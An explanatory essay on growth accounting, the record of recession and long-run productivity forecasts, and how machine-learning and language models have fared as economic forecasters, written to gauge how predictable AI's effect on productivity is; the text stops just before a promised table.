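# Endogenous growth, unpredictable business cycles and the limits of forecasting AI's effect on productivity

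## What do economists mean by growth, productivity and the business cycle?

Economic growth is the increase in the quantity of goods and services that an economy produces. Productivity is the amount it produces from a given quantity of work and equipment, and rising productivity is the main source of higher living standards over the long run. Output rises quickly in some years, slowly in others, and occasionally falls. Economists call these swings the business cycle. Forecasters have found both growth and the business cycle hard to predict.

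Artificial intelligence (AI) has made that difficulty matter more. Economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, class AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, as electricity and the computer did. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, think it likely that AI will have large and persistent effects on productivity. They find that its effects on the whole economy have been small so far, and they are very unsure how large the later effects will be or when they will come. Published estimates differ by orders of magnitude. How well, then, can anyone forecast AI's effect on productivity over the next year, decade or generation?

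### Output and productivity

The usual measure of output is gross domestic product (GDP). *Gross domestic product (GDP)*, a glossary entry from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, gives the official American definition, which is the value of the final goods and services that the country produces. Counting only final goods and services prevents double counting. A baker's contribution to GDP is the value of the bread minus the value of the flour, because the miller's contribution already includes the flour. GDP also equals household consumption plus private investment plus government purchases plus exports minus imports. Economists remove the effect of rising prices before they compare one year with another, and they normally use "growth" to mean an increase in the result, real GDP.

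Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise because of better technology, but *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a handbook chapter from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), lists several other causes, including more skilled workers, better management and more equipment per worker. The headline American figure covers only the "nonfarm business sector", not the whole economy. BLS leaves out government, for example, because statisticians estimate government output mainly from what its employees earn, so measured productivity would show little or no growth even if employees got more done per hour. A government agency that used AI to do the same work in half the time would therefore not raise the headline figure.

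Output per hour also goes up when a firm simply buys its staff more machines, even if nobody has invented anything. Total factor productivity (TFP) is an attempt to take that part out. The method goes back to the economist Robert Solow, who in 1957 wrote output as a level of technology multiplied by some function of capital (buildings, machines, software) and labour. From this he derived the growth-accounting identity:

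*growth of output = growth of TFP + (capital's share × growth of capital) + (labour's share × growth of labour)*

The shares are the fractions of total income that go to the owners of capital and to workers, and they add up to one. They serve as weights because Solow assumed perfectly competitive markets, in which each input earns what it adds to output. An input's share of income then equals the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1%. Solow also assumed constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both inputs doubles output.

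In the United States, about 60% of output goes to workers and 40% to capital, according to *What will our economic future look like?*, a web guide to an economic model from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. Suppose that in one year output and capital each grow by 3% and labour by 1%. Capital contributes 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 percentage points of output growth and labour contributes 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points. The remaining 1.2 points are TFP growth. Labour productivity grows by 2%, the difference between output growth and labour growth. Of those 2 points, 1.2 come from TFP and 0.8 (0.4 × 2) from "capital deepening", the growth of capital relative to labour.

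BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that in 2025 US output grew 2.6%, capital 2.7% and labour 1.1%. The labour figure includes improvements in workers' education and experience as well as extra hours. TFP, the part of output growth that capital and labour don't account for, grew 0.8%. It has grown by an average of 0.9% a year since 1987, with a stronger period from 2000 to 2007 (1.3% a year) and a weaker one from 2007 to 2019 (0.6%). An AI effect of half a percentage point a year would be nearly as large as the 0.7-point difference between those two periods.

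Statisticians cannot observe TFP directly. They calculate it by subtraction, so it includes everything they did not count as capital or labour: new technology, but also better management, economies of scale, the movement of workers from weak firms to strong ones, and measurement error. The estimates are also revised. BLS first put 2024 TFP growth in the private business sector at 1.3%, then raised the figure to 1.5% in December 2025 and 1.6% in March 2026. The total revision of 0.3 points is a third of the long-run average growth rate.

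### Trend, cycle and recession

Economists think of output as a slow-moving trend with a cycle around it. They observe only total output, so they have to estimate how much of it is trend and how much is cycle. When growth drops from 3% to 1%, the trend may have slowed or the economy may be in a temporary weak patch, and economists cannot tell which from the growth figure alone.

Recessions can be dated without that split. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, dates them, and the government publishes no list of its own. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, the committee identifies the months in which economic activity peaked and reached its trough, and the period between them is the recession. The fall in activity must be significant, spread across the economy and last more than a few months,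 though an extreme result on one criterion can make up for a weak one on another. The committee counted the 2020 downturn as a recession, although it lasted only two months, from February to April, because the fall in activity was so deep and widespread.

The committee consults six monthly series: personal income excluding government transfers, payroll employment, employment in the household survey, consumer spending, manufacturing and trade sales, and industrial production. It has no formula for weighing them, but in recent decades it has relied most on income and payroll employment, according to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating*. Newspapers often use a simpler rule, two consecutive quarters of falling GDP. The committee rejects this rule, partly because two tiny declines would satisfy it and partly because GDP is only one measure of activity. The 2001 recession did not meet it.

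A recession, in this sense, is a period when activity is falling. It ends when activity starts to rise, even if the level is still low. The committee put the trough of the financial-crisis recession in June 2009, but payroll employment did not pass its earlier peak until May 2014. Activity can take even longer to return to its old trend path, and may never do so. Growth can also slow without a recession. Unemployment rose from 4.4% in May 2007 to 5.0% that December while activity was still expanding, but more slowly than its trend.

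The National Bureau of Economic Research's Business Cycle Dating Committee waits to date a peak or trough until it is sure and the statistical agencies have made their routine revisions. Since 1980 it has announced peaks four to twelve months after they occurred, and troughs eight to twenty-one months after. In December 2008 it announced that a recession had begun a year earlier. That recession lasted eighteen months, so it was already two-thirds over.

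### Levels and growth rates

Suppose a new technology makes every worker a fifth more productive and then improves no further. Output grows faster while firms adopt it, ends up a fifth higher than it would have been, and then grows at the old rate. Economists call this a level effect. A growth effect permanently raises the growth rate, so the gap between the new path and the old one widens every year.

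A one-time rise in the level of GDP and a permanent rise in its growth rate are easy to confuse while they are under way. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post on the economist Timothy Taylor's blog, gives an illustrative calculation in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, about half of the economy's inputs, and GDP ends up 19% higher after a few decades. If the change took twenty years, it would add roughly 0.9 percentage points to annual growth, so an economy that would have grown by 2% a year would grow by 2.9% and then fall back to 2%. An economy whose growth rose permanently from 2% to 3% would be 22% above its old path after twenty years. That is so close to 19% that even excellent data from those two decades would not show which of the two had happened. After fifty years, the economy with permanently faster growth would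 be 63% above its old path, while the one with the level effect would still be 19% above.

Growth rates also mislead because they compound. An economy that grows at a rate *g* for 15 years becomes (1 + *g*)^15 times as large. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) recommend first deciding how much richer people will plausibly be in 15 years, then finding the growth rate that this requires. They expect most people to arrive at much lower rates this way than if asked for a rate directly.

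| Growth per year | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.35 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |

At 2% annual growth, close to the recent American norm, the economy is about a third larger after 15 years. Doubling it in that time takes 4.7% a year, more than twice the usual rate. If growth stayed at 2% for the first five years, it would have to average about 6.1% over the next ten to double the economy in 15. Growth of 16.6% a year for 15 years would make the economy ten times its present size.

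### Where technology comes from

Whether AI produces a level effect or a growth effect depends partly on what drives technical progress. Solow's model takes the pace of that progress as given and does not explain it. Firms can add capital, but each extra machine adds less output than the one before, so without technical progress output per person would eventually stop rising. All lasting growth in living standards therefore comes from technical progress. On this view, AI is something like a windfall. A forecaster has to judge how large it is and how quickly firms will adopt it, and can then add it to the existing trend.

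In the 1980s, economists began to develop an alternative called endogenous growth theory. "Endogenous" means "arising from within". In this theory, technology results from decisions people make inside the economy, such as paying for research or education. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, describes a loop in which higher output creates the conditions for still higher output. For example, a richer economy can pay for more researchers, whose discoveries make it richer still. Ideas are well suited to this because any number of people can use the same idea at once. AI could matter far more in such an economy, since it might do some of the research.

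A loop of this kind may not make growth permanently faster, because new ideas may become harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones. In the model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a one-time increase in research effort raises the stock of ideas in the long run but does not change its long-run growth rate. This is again a level effect, though it comes from inside the economy.

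### Estimates, forecasts and scenarios

People may use the same kind of growth figure to describe the present, predict the future or work out the consequences of an assumption.

The growth figure for the latest quarter is an estimate, and often a rough one. In late October 2026 BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put American growth in the third quarter at 3.4%. Four weeks later, with more complete data, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the figure to 4.3%. These are annual rates, so 4.3% means that output rose by about 1.1% in three months. A revision of only a fifth of a percent of GDP therefore added 0.9 percentage points to the growth rate. The revision to labour productivity growth was larger. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised the third-quarter figure from 3.6% to 4.9%, almost entirely because of the new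 output data. Over the four quarters to the third quarter, productivity grew by 2.4%, barely above its 2.3% average since the end of 2019, so the high quarterly figure is poor evidence of an acceleration.

For the quarter still in progress, economists make a "nowcast", an estimate based on the monthly data already available. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026), written on the day of the GDP revision, gives a nowcast of 2.9% for the fourth quarter alongside the official 4.3% for the third.

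A forecast is a claim about what is likely to happen, and events can prove it wrong. For example, Moll and Imas point to a bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033, which the published figures will settle. It is not always clear whether a claim is a forecast. Moll and Imas also call growth of 4–5% a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, but say they are not making a forecast.

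A scenario states what would follow if certain assumptions held. Korinek and colleagues, writing for Anthropic's research institute, vary how many tasks AI can do, how widely firms use it and how much it saves on each task, and calculate GDP in 2030 for each set of values. They attach no probabilities to the results, which range from 1.6% to 32% above GDP in an economy without AI. An outcome far from all of their scenarios would mean that the assumptions did not hold, not that the calculations were wrong.

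Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI and ran the answers through the model. According to Anthropic, about 10% of respondents held views in line with the most extreme scenario. The scenarios have no probabilities attached, and readers could easily mistake this share of respondents for a one-in-ten chance that the most extreme one will come true.

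## How well have recessions and booms been predicted a year or two ahead?

Banks, research firms and international organisations publish growth forecasts for the current year and the next. Economists have compared several decades of these forecasts, for dozens of countries, with the official figures. Forecasters have rarely predicted a recession a year ahead, and they have missed booms too.

### The record in 63 countries

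An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, compared forecasts with outcomes in 29 advanced and 34 emerging economies from 1992 to 2014. They took private forecasts from Consensus Forecasts, a publication that averages the predictions of economists at banks and research firms, and official forecasts from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which publishes them each April and October. They defined a recession as any calendar year in which real GDP fell, a cruder rule than the NBER committee's. By that definition, 153 of the 1,306 country-years, or about 12%, were recessions.

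| Date of forecast | Recessions forecast, private (of 153) | Recessions forecast, IMF (of 153) | Average overprediction in recessions, private (points) | Average overprediction in recessions, IMF (points) | False alarms, private (of 1,153) | False alarms, IMF (of 1,153) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, year before | 5 | 6 | 5.85 | 5.85 | 8 | 14 |
| October, year before | 14 | 17 | 4.82 | 5.15 | 18 | 11 |
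| April, recession year | 84 | 81 | 2.01 | 1.94 | 27 | 24 |
| October, recession year | 118 | 113 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 33 | 27 |

In April of the year before a recession, the average forecast was for growth of about 3%, and private forecasters expected output to fall in only 5 of the 153 recessions. Between October of that year and the following April, they cut their forecasts in 147 cases, but by too little. In October of the recession year, they still expected growth in 35 cases. The early errors were larger in emerging economies (7.35 percentage points) than in advanced ones (4.68).

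False alarms were rare. In April of the year before, private forecasters predicted 13 recessions, 5 of which happened. False alarms became more common as the year went on, but in many of the later ones, forecasters predicted growth just below zero and actual growth was just above it.

The IMF's forecasts were no better than the private sector's, and their errors had a correlation above 0.9. The private forecasts made in October of the year before were more accurate than the IMF's in 47 countries and less accurate in 16, though most of these differences were not statistically significant.

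Consensus forecasts have rarely predicted recessions the year before they happened. Loungani's 2001 study, summarised in Loungani and Trehan's *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn* (2002), covered 72 recessions up to 1999. In April of the year before, the consensus was for growth in all but two cases, Russia and Ukraine in 1996. Ahir and Loungani (2014) counted 62 recessions during the worldwide slump of 2008–09 and found that the consensus had predicted none of them by September of the year before. But in September 2009 forecasters predicted that eight countries would be in recession in 2010, and three of them were.

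An and colleagues also studied 175 booms, which they defined as years when a country's growth was more than one standard deviation above its own average. Forecasts for boom years started close to the average for all years and rose too slowly. In December of the boom year, they were still about 1.5 percentage points too low. If AI raised growth sharply, the first years would probably count as booms under this definition, and forecasts for those years would be too low if they followed the same pattern.

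### Why forecasters miss turning points

Some recessions follow events that nobody could have forecast. In January 1990 the consensus forecast for American growth in 1991 was 2.5%, and it stayed above 2% until Iraq invaded Kuwait. The data also arrive late, so forecasters may not know that a recession has begun. In late August 1990, a month into the recession, Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told colleagues that anyone who thought the country was already in recession was almost certainly mistaken. An and colleagues got nearly the same results when they left out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis, so sudden financial crises do not account for the pattern.

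Forecasting models may also be at fault. Many of them describe an economy that returns to a steady state after a disturbance, so they seldom generate a large swing in either direction. That would explain why forecasters miss both booms and recessions but predict recoveries well, since growth usually does return to normal after a recession. Loungani and Trehan report that across 26 industrialised countries, the average forecast error was about 0.3 percentage points at the start of a recovery year and almost 2 points at the start of a recession year. In Britain, forecasters expected throughout 1991 that growth would be normal in 1992, but the recession continued into a second year.

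A third explanation is psychological. In 1987 the economist William Nordhaus argued that forecasters take in news too slowly, good or bad, and spread over many months a revision that they should make at once. This can be tested. If forecasters use all the information they have, each revision responds only to fresh news, and nobody can predict it from the revision before. An and colleagues therefore estimated

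*revision from April to October = a + b × (revision from the previous October to April)*

with an adjustment for each country. Full use of information implies *b* = 0. They found 0.35 for private forecasts and 0.21 for the IMF's. A private forecaster who had cut a forecast by one point by April could on average expect to cut it by another third of a point by October.

That supports Nordhaus in general but explains less about recessions than it seems to. When An and colleagues estimated *b* separately for recession years, the figure for private forecasts fell to about 0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Forecasters revise slowly in ordinary years and much faster once a recession is under way. Aktuğ and Rezghi (2025) dispute even the general finding. In *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Forecasts*, they used IMF forecasts for more than 150 countries and found that forecasters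 overreact to news, though less when the news is bad.

Forecasters may also avoid predicting recessions to protect their reputations. A false alarm may damage a forecaster's reputation more than a correct prediction improves it, and being wrong is safer when others are wrong too. Loungani and Trehan cite evidence from three countries that individual forecasters move towards the previous month's consensus. But IMF staff and bank economists presumably face different pressures and still make almost identical errors, so incentives are unlikely to be the main cause.

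### What an average forecast can show

Forecasters have a better defence than any of these, which is that a good forecast of growth should hardly ever be negative. A published growth figure is usually an average over the possible outcomes. Suppose that growth is 2.5% in a normal year and −2% in a recession, and let *p* be the probability of a recession. The average is

*(1 − p) × 2.5 + p × (−2) = 2.5 − 4.5p*

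The forecast is below zero only if the recession probability *p* is greater than 2.5 / 4.5, or about 56%. At 12%, the share of recession years in the 63 countries, the forecast is 1.96%. At 30% it is 1.15%, and at 50% it is still slightly positive. A forecaster could correctly see that the risk of recession had more than doubled and still publish a forecast that An and colleagues would count as a missed recession.

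Selecting recession years afterwards also makes any forecaster look too optimistic. In this example, someone who knew only the usual odds and forecast 1.96% growth every year would be right on average but nearly 4 points too high in recession years. The average error for recessions in advanced economies was not much worse, at 4.68 points for forecasts made in April of the year before. Selecting boom years likewise makes forecasters look too pessimistic.

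The defence explains why forecasts are seldom negative, but not why they were barely lower than usual before recessions. If forecasters had seen the probability of recession rise from 12% to 30%, the example's forecast would have dropped by 0.8 points. But the forecasts for recession years started very close to the average for all years and began to diverge only around the middle of the year before. Until then, forecasters evidently saw nothing unusual. The defence also requires forecasts to be right on average over good and bad years. In *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts, 2004–17*, Celasun, Lee and colleagues (2021) found little bias in the IMF's short-term forecasts, but those for two to five years ahead tended to be too high. In *Looking for Underlying Structure in WEO Forecasts*, Sholomytskyi (2026) also found the IMF's forecasts too optimistic for 29 economies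 from 1999 to 2023. So forecasts made two years ahead appear to have been too high even on average.

The economist Scott Sumner offered a different explanation on Econlib in 2023. He argued that if the Federal Reserve could see a recession coming, it would usually cut interest rates and prevent it, so the recessions that do occur are mostly the ones nobody foresaw. This is probably partly true for the United States. It is less convincing for Finland or Portugal, which have shared an interest rate with the rest of the euro area since 1999 and cannot set their own.

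### Forecasts stated as probabilities

An average hides the risk of recession, but forecasters can state that risk directly. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs every quarter, has asked American forecasters since 1968 for the probability that real GDP will fall in the coming quarter. Rekenthaler, in *Can Economists Help Investors Avoid Recessions?*, found ten episodes in which the average answer rose above 30%. Eight corresponded to recessions, and two, in 1988 and 2022, were false alarms.

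This is a far better record than that of the growth forecasts, but the warnings usually came after the recession had started. In August 1990, a month into the recession, the average probability was 17.9%, and it reached 41.5% only in November. Rekenthaler also tried a threshold of 20%, which gave earlier warning of the downturns that began in 1980 and 2007 but produced several more false alarms. He found that accuracy dropped sharply for quarters further ahead. His count does not show whether GDP fell about 30% of the time when forecasters put the chance at 30%, which is the proper test of a probability.

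The survey's growth forecasts lose their value just as quickly. According to *Predicting Economic Recessions Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017), the survey's forecasts for three quarters ahead explained only 4–5% of the variation in quarterly growth. Probabilities express what forecasters know about next year more accurately, but using them does not add to that knowledge.

### From the pandemic to 2026

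The 2020 recession is the clearest case of a shock from outside the economy. Page (2024) reviews the European Central Bank's growth projections since the pandemic began, but excludes the swings of 2020 as impossible to predict.

Two years later forecasters made the opposite mistake. Inflation was high, the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates quickly, and in October 2022 a Bloomberg headline put the chance of an American recession at 100%. Sumner recalls that the consensus among economists was for a recession in 2023, but none came. That outcome showed the 100% forecast was wrong, though it would not have discredited a forecast of 40%, since events with a 40% chance fail to happen more often than not.

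Goulet Coulombe (2026), in *LGB+*, shows how statistical models went wrong in the same period. Output of materials for nondurable goods, for example, had usually fallen sharply before a recession. It fell again after the interest-rate rises of 2022, but supply chains were still abnormal after the pandemic and no recession followed. Of the forecasts he compared, only those of the Survey of Professional Forecasters did not predict one. The same forecasters had raised their average probability of a fall in GDP above 30% in 2022, but at that probability the average forecast of GDP growth is still positive.

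Recent evaluations by official forecasters do not reveal an easily corrected bias. Page finds that the ECB's growth projections since 2022 have been very reliable for the next few months but too optimistic a year ahead, partly because interest rates rose more than the projections had assumed. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) finds the opposite for Britain, where growth since 2021 has on average been stronger than forecast. The Bank also compared its forecasts with a survey of outside forecasters and three kinds of statistical or economic model. None would have done better over the past decade, and all have been less accurate since 2020. The Bank attributes this mainly to a more volatile economy rather than a fault in its own methods.

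A single shock can make forecasts wrong for years. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the British government's official forecasts, attributes much of its error for the financial year 2024–25 to unexpected shocks, above all the jump in energy prices in 2022 (*Forecast evaluation report 2026*, 2026). Forecasters can also overreact. NL4WorldBank's *Economic growth in 2025 has defied the gloomy expectations* (2025) reports that they cut their forecasts for world growth in 2025 after the American tariff increases that April, and that by May the consensus was for one of the weakest years in recent times. By December their forecasts were back at about 2.7%, roughly where they had started.

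The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in April, describes a world economy that had been doing better than forecast until war began in the Middle East. By June, oil prices had risen further and the Strait of Hormuz was closed, according to the ECB's *Eurosystem staff macroeconomic projections for the euro area, June 2026* (2026). The ECB's central projection assumed that energy prices would fall fairly quickly, in line with futures prices, so its growth forecast depended on predicting the course of the war.

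### Machine-learning and language models as forecasters

Computer models have forecast growth better than professional forecasters in some tests. Goulet Coulombe's *LGB+* paper has one of the fuller comparisons. He trained several machine-learning models on a large database of American economic series, using data from 1961 onwards, and had them forecast GDP growth one, two and four quarters ahead. Each forecast used only data from before the forecast date, and he re-estimated the models every two years. The table gives the typical size of each model's error relative to that of a simple benchmark, which predicts growth from its last four quarterly values. A figure below 1 means the model's error was smaller than the benchmark's. Kernel ridge regression is a method for fitting curved relationships, and TabPFN is a neural network trained in advance on artificial data.

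| Period and quarters ahead | Professional forecasters | Kernel ridge regression | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2019, one | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 2007–2019, two | 0.93 | 1.04 | 0.99 |
| 2007–2019, four | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 2022–early 2025, one | 1.20 | 1.11 | 1.02 |
| 2022–early 2025, two | 1.31 | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| 2022–early 2025, four | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

Before the pandemic, no forecaster or model beat the simple benchmark by more than 16%. In forecasts a year ahead, the professionals and the two models were about equally accurate. Since 2022, most of the seven machine-learning models compared have had smaller GDP errors than the professionals at every horizon, but that period covers only 13 quarters and no recession. The same kinds of model forecast unemployment and industrial production very poorly in those years, and the professionals mostly did better.

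An average error also doesn't show how bad the worst misses were. A companion paper, *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026), borrows a measure from investment analysis. It treats the benchmark's error minus the model's error in each quarter as the return on an investment, then divides the average return by a measure of the losses in quarters when the model did worse than the benchmark. A model that usually beats the benchmark slightly but occasionally does far worse scores poorly. By this measure, professional forecasters were well ahead of most models on GDP one quarter ahead, and clearly ahead of all of them at longer horizons. A central bank might therefore reasonably prefer the professionals, even if a model had a smaller average error.

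Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are harder to test. Their training text already contains the growth figures of past years, so a model that "forecasts" 2009 may only be recalling it. Researchers often instruct the model to ignore everything after a given date. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) tested this approach in *Fake Date Tests*. They gave each model the same economic statistics and the same instruction twice, changing only the stated date of the forecast, which was either the true date or one long after the model's release. The two sets of forecasts would match if the instruction worked, but none of the models they tested passed. Recall can also hide poor forecasting. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT's simulated forecasts of past American inflation were about as good as standard benchmarks, but the forecasts they collected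 in real time were mostly inaccurate and out of date.

Only forecasts of figures not yet published avoid this problem. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four language models with web search, all released in 2025, estimate 16 American indicators every hour until the official release, for releases from December 2025 to May 2026. They scored the estimates by how well they anticipated the stock market's reaction to each release, with the median forecast of professional economists set at zero and a perfect score at 1. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 0.004, effectively tying with the economists. For GDP, they also simulated a one-dollar bet each hour on the model's latest estimate. Three of the four models earned more than the Atlanta Federal Reserve's nowcast, though the New York Federal Reserve's earned even more. GPT-5 made 1,423 bets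 in one of these contests, but a single GDP figure settled them all, so they are much weaker evidence than 1,423 independent bets would be.

These were estimates of a quarter already under way or just finished, which are much easier to make than forecasts of the next year. André, Bessec and Goulby (2025) found that, for French GDP over similarly short horizons, the Banque de France's own models beat language models in calm periods but did worse in exceptional ones such as the pandemic.

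Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, tested a longer horizon. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answer the ECB's quarterly survey of professional forecasters as 2,368 different economists, giving it the latest ECB statement and current data each time. They compared its median answer with the human median in 50 survey rounds. Its largest advantage on growth was at two years ahead, where its average error was 0.6 percentage points and the humans' was 0.9, but this result came from 2013 to 2023, years that its training text could have covered. In the six rounds from 2024 to mid-2025, after its training data ended, its error for current-year growth was 0.17 points and the humans' was 0.20. For the next year, both had an error of 0.20. Six rounds are too few to separate skill from luck, and euro-area output grew in both 2024 and 2025, so these rounds did not test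 whether the model or the humans could predict a recession.

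## How well has growth been predicted over a decade or longer?

A ten-year growth forecast is in some ways easier to make than a one-year forecast. The forecaster does not need to know when the next recession will start, because a recession and the recovery after it roughly cancel out over a decade, provided the recovery is complete. The number of workers is also fairly predictable, since nearly everyone who will be working in ten years has already been born. Productivity is harder to predict. In *Long-Term Economic Growth and Budget Projections*, a study for the US Congress, Cashell (2006) notes that forecasters often extend the recent productivity trend, sometimes adjusting it to suit their optimism or pessimism. This method fails when the trend changes, which has happened three times in the US since the Second World War, and each time forecasters took years to recognise the change.

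### Three changes in American productivity growth

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) prepares the economic forecasts Congress uses for the federal budget. CBO's review of its own forecasting record (2023) dates the three shifts and gives the growth of output per hour in each period. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, collected the long-run forecasts economists were publishing at the time.

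| Period | Actual productivity growth per year | Long-run forecasts published shortly before or as it began |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 2.8% | – |
| 1974–1996 | about 1.5% | 2.8% (White House economists, 1971) |
| 1997–2005 | over 3% | 1.2% to 1.4% (three forecasters, early 1997) |
| 2006–2022 | 1.4% | 2.1% to 2.6% (the same three, early 2004) |

In the early 1970s the Council of Economic Advisers, the president's economists, expected productivity to keep growing 2.8% a year. The council cut its estimate to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. The last figure was right, but it came five years after the slowdown began. The delay is understandable, because an oil embargo and a deep recession had just hit the economy, and either could have depressed productivity for a while without changing its trend. Some economists outside government were still very optimistic about the trend in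 1977.

Forecasters were at their most pessimistic when productivity growth surged in the 1990s. In 1997 the economist Alan Blinder put the trend at 1.1%, the average of the previous 23 years. Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has covered long-run productivity since 1992, were 1.6% in 1995, 1.4% in 1997 and 1.7% in early 1999, then jumped to 2.4% in 2000. Economists now usually date the acceleration to the middle of the decade, so forecasters again took about five years to recognize it. Errors in growth rates compound, so nine years of growth at 3% instead of 1.2% leave output per hour 17% higher.

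Forecasters caught up, but were soon too optimistic. The forecast of productivity growth in the Survey of Professional Forecasters reached 2.6% in 2004, just before actual growth fell to about half that rate. The 2007–09 recession then made the slowdown hard to see, because weak growth looked like a temporary effect of the financial crisis. In 2014, Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella were still assembling evidence, in *Following the Trend*, that the slowdown had begun before the recession. CBO wrote in 2023 that the causes of the slowdown were not fully understood.

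### Why recognition took years

Productivity growth jumps about from year to year, by roughly as much as the trend itself moved in the 1970s or 1990s. One good year is therefore weak evidence of a better trend. Edge and colleagues describe the problem with a simple model. Growth in any year is a trend plus a random disturbance, and the trend itself drifts by a small random amount. A forecaster who knows the relative size of the two should update like this:

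*new trend estimate = old estimate + λ × (latest growth − old estimate)*

The gain, λ, is the share of each surprise that the forecaster treats as a lasting change. Edge and colleagues used 0.115 as their main value, so if growth comes in one percentage point above the estimate, the estimate should rise by about a tenth of a point.

If the trend jumps from 1.3% to 3% and stays there, a forecaster using this rule will have closed only 46% of the gap after five years, and will put the trend at about 2.1%. After ten years the estimate will be about 2.5%. The rule closely matches the published forecasts of the 1990s, including the dip in 1997 and the sharp rise in 2000, and matches those of the 1970s fairly well.

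A forecaster who uses a higher gain learns faster but also reacts more to noise. With a gain of 0.219, the estimate falls from 2.8% in 1974 to 1.2% in 1976, then rises to 1.9% a year later. By 2004 it reaches 3.2%, just before growth slowed. Economists also don't know the right gain. One estimate that Edge and colleagues cite has a 90% confidence range that includes zero, so the data behind it could not rule out a trend that never changes.

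The early productivity figures were also wrong. In early 1997 the official data showed productivity growth of 0.2% for 1995 and 0.7% for 1996. Three years later, after revisions and a change in how statisticians measured output, the figures for those years were 1.0% and 2.7%. The data available before 1999 showed no acceleration. The early data for the 1970s were too low as well, which exaggerated the slowdown. The rule puts the trend at 1.4% using the figures available in January 1980, but at 1.9% using the figures as revised by 2004.

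So forecasters can be slow to recognize a shift in growth without being careless. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson reach a similar conclusion about CBO's growth forecasts from 1976 to 2019. They show that forecasters who revise their beliefs correctly can still produce forecasts with the familiar faults, including errors that look predictable afterwards, if they do not know the process that generates the data. The slowest movements in that process are the hardest to learn. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues are more hopeful. Their statistical model lets long-run growth drift, and it detected shifts promptly when they applied it to the data as first published. But they built the model after those shifts were known, an advantage that forecasters at the time did not have.

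Misjudging the trend can also change the economy. In Edge and colleagues' model, when everyone recognises at once that productivity will grow faster, interest rates jump, and investment and employment fall sharply. When people recognise it only gradually, investment and employment boom for a long time, which is closer to what happened in the late 1990s.

Forecasters face the same problem in 2026. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) puts the trend in American productivity growth at 2.5%, the strongest since the 1997–2005 revival. In the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), the median ten-year forecast for productivity growth was 1.8% a year, up from 1.6% a year earlier. The updating rule would raise a forecast by about as much after two years of growth at 2.5%. The same forecasters left their ten-year forecast for GDP growth at 2.1%,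 so they appear to expect slower growth in hours worked to offset the gain. The ten-year forecast for GDP growth in the Philadelphia Fed's Livingston Survey (2026) was also unchanged in June, at 2.0%.

Consensus Economics' *The Growth Forecast Puzzle* notes that long-term forecasts generally rise only after a long period of strong growth, and that forecasters have agreed more with pessimists about technology than with optimists. A low ten-year forecast is therefore poor evidence that AI will have little effect. Forecasts were also low in 1997.

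### The budget office's own record

CBO has published evaluations of its forecasts for many years. The latest, CBO (2025), compares them with those of the presidential administration, the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the Blue Chip consensus, an average of about 50 private forecasts. The 2023 edition gives these errors for forecasts of average GDP growth over five years, made from 1979 to 2018:

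| Forecaster | Average error (points) | Typical size of error, ignoring direction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CBO | +0.2 | 0.8 |
| Administration | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| Blue Chip | +0.1 | 0.8 |

CBO and the private forecasters were nearly unbiased, and the administration was somewhat too optimistic. But an error of 0.8 points a year is large when growth averages 2% or 3%. CBO estimated in 2023, based on its past errors, that growth over the next five years had about a two-thirds chance of averaging between 0.6% and 3.1%. An AI boost of one point a year would have fit within that range. The three forecasters also tended to be wrong at the same time, so their agreement was little reassurance.

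Cashell found that forecasts of growth in a single year were about as accurate five years ahead as one year ahead. From 1985 to 2004, CBO's forecasts missed by an average of 1.21 percentage points for the next year and 1.24 for the fifth year ahead. The next-year forecasts had little advantage because growth in any one year depends heavily on the business cycle, which forecasters could not predict even a year ahead.

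A better test is whether the forecasts beat a simple rule. Cashell's year-by-year figures are enough to try two. One rule predicts that growth over the next five years will equal the average of the last five full years. The other always predicts 3%, roughly the average since the war. The table shows three non-overlapping periods, then the average miss over all 11 of CBO's forecasts from 1990 to 2000.

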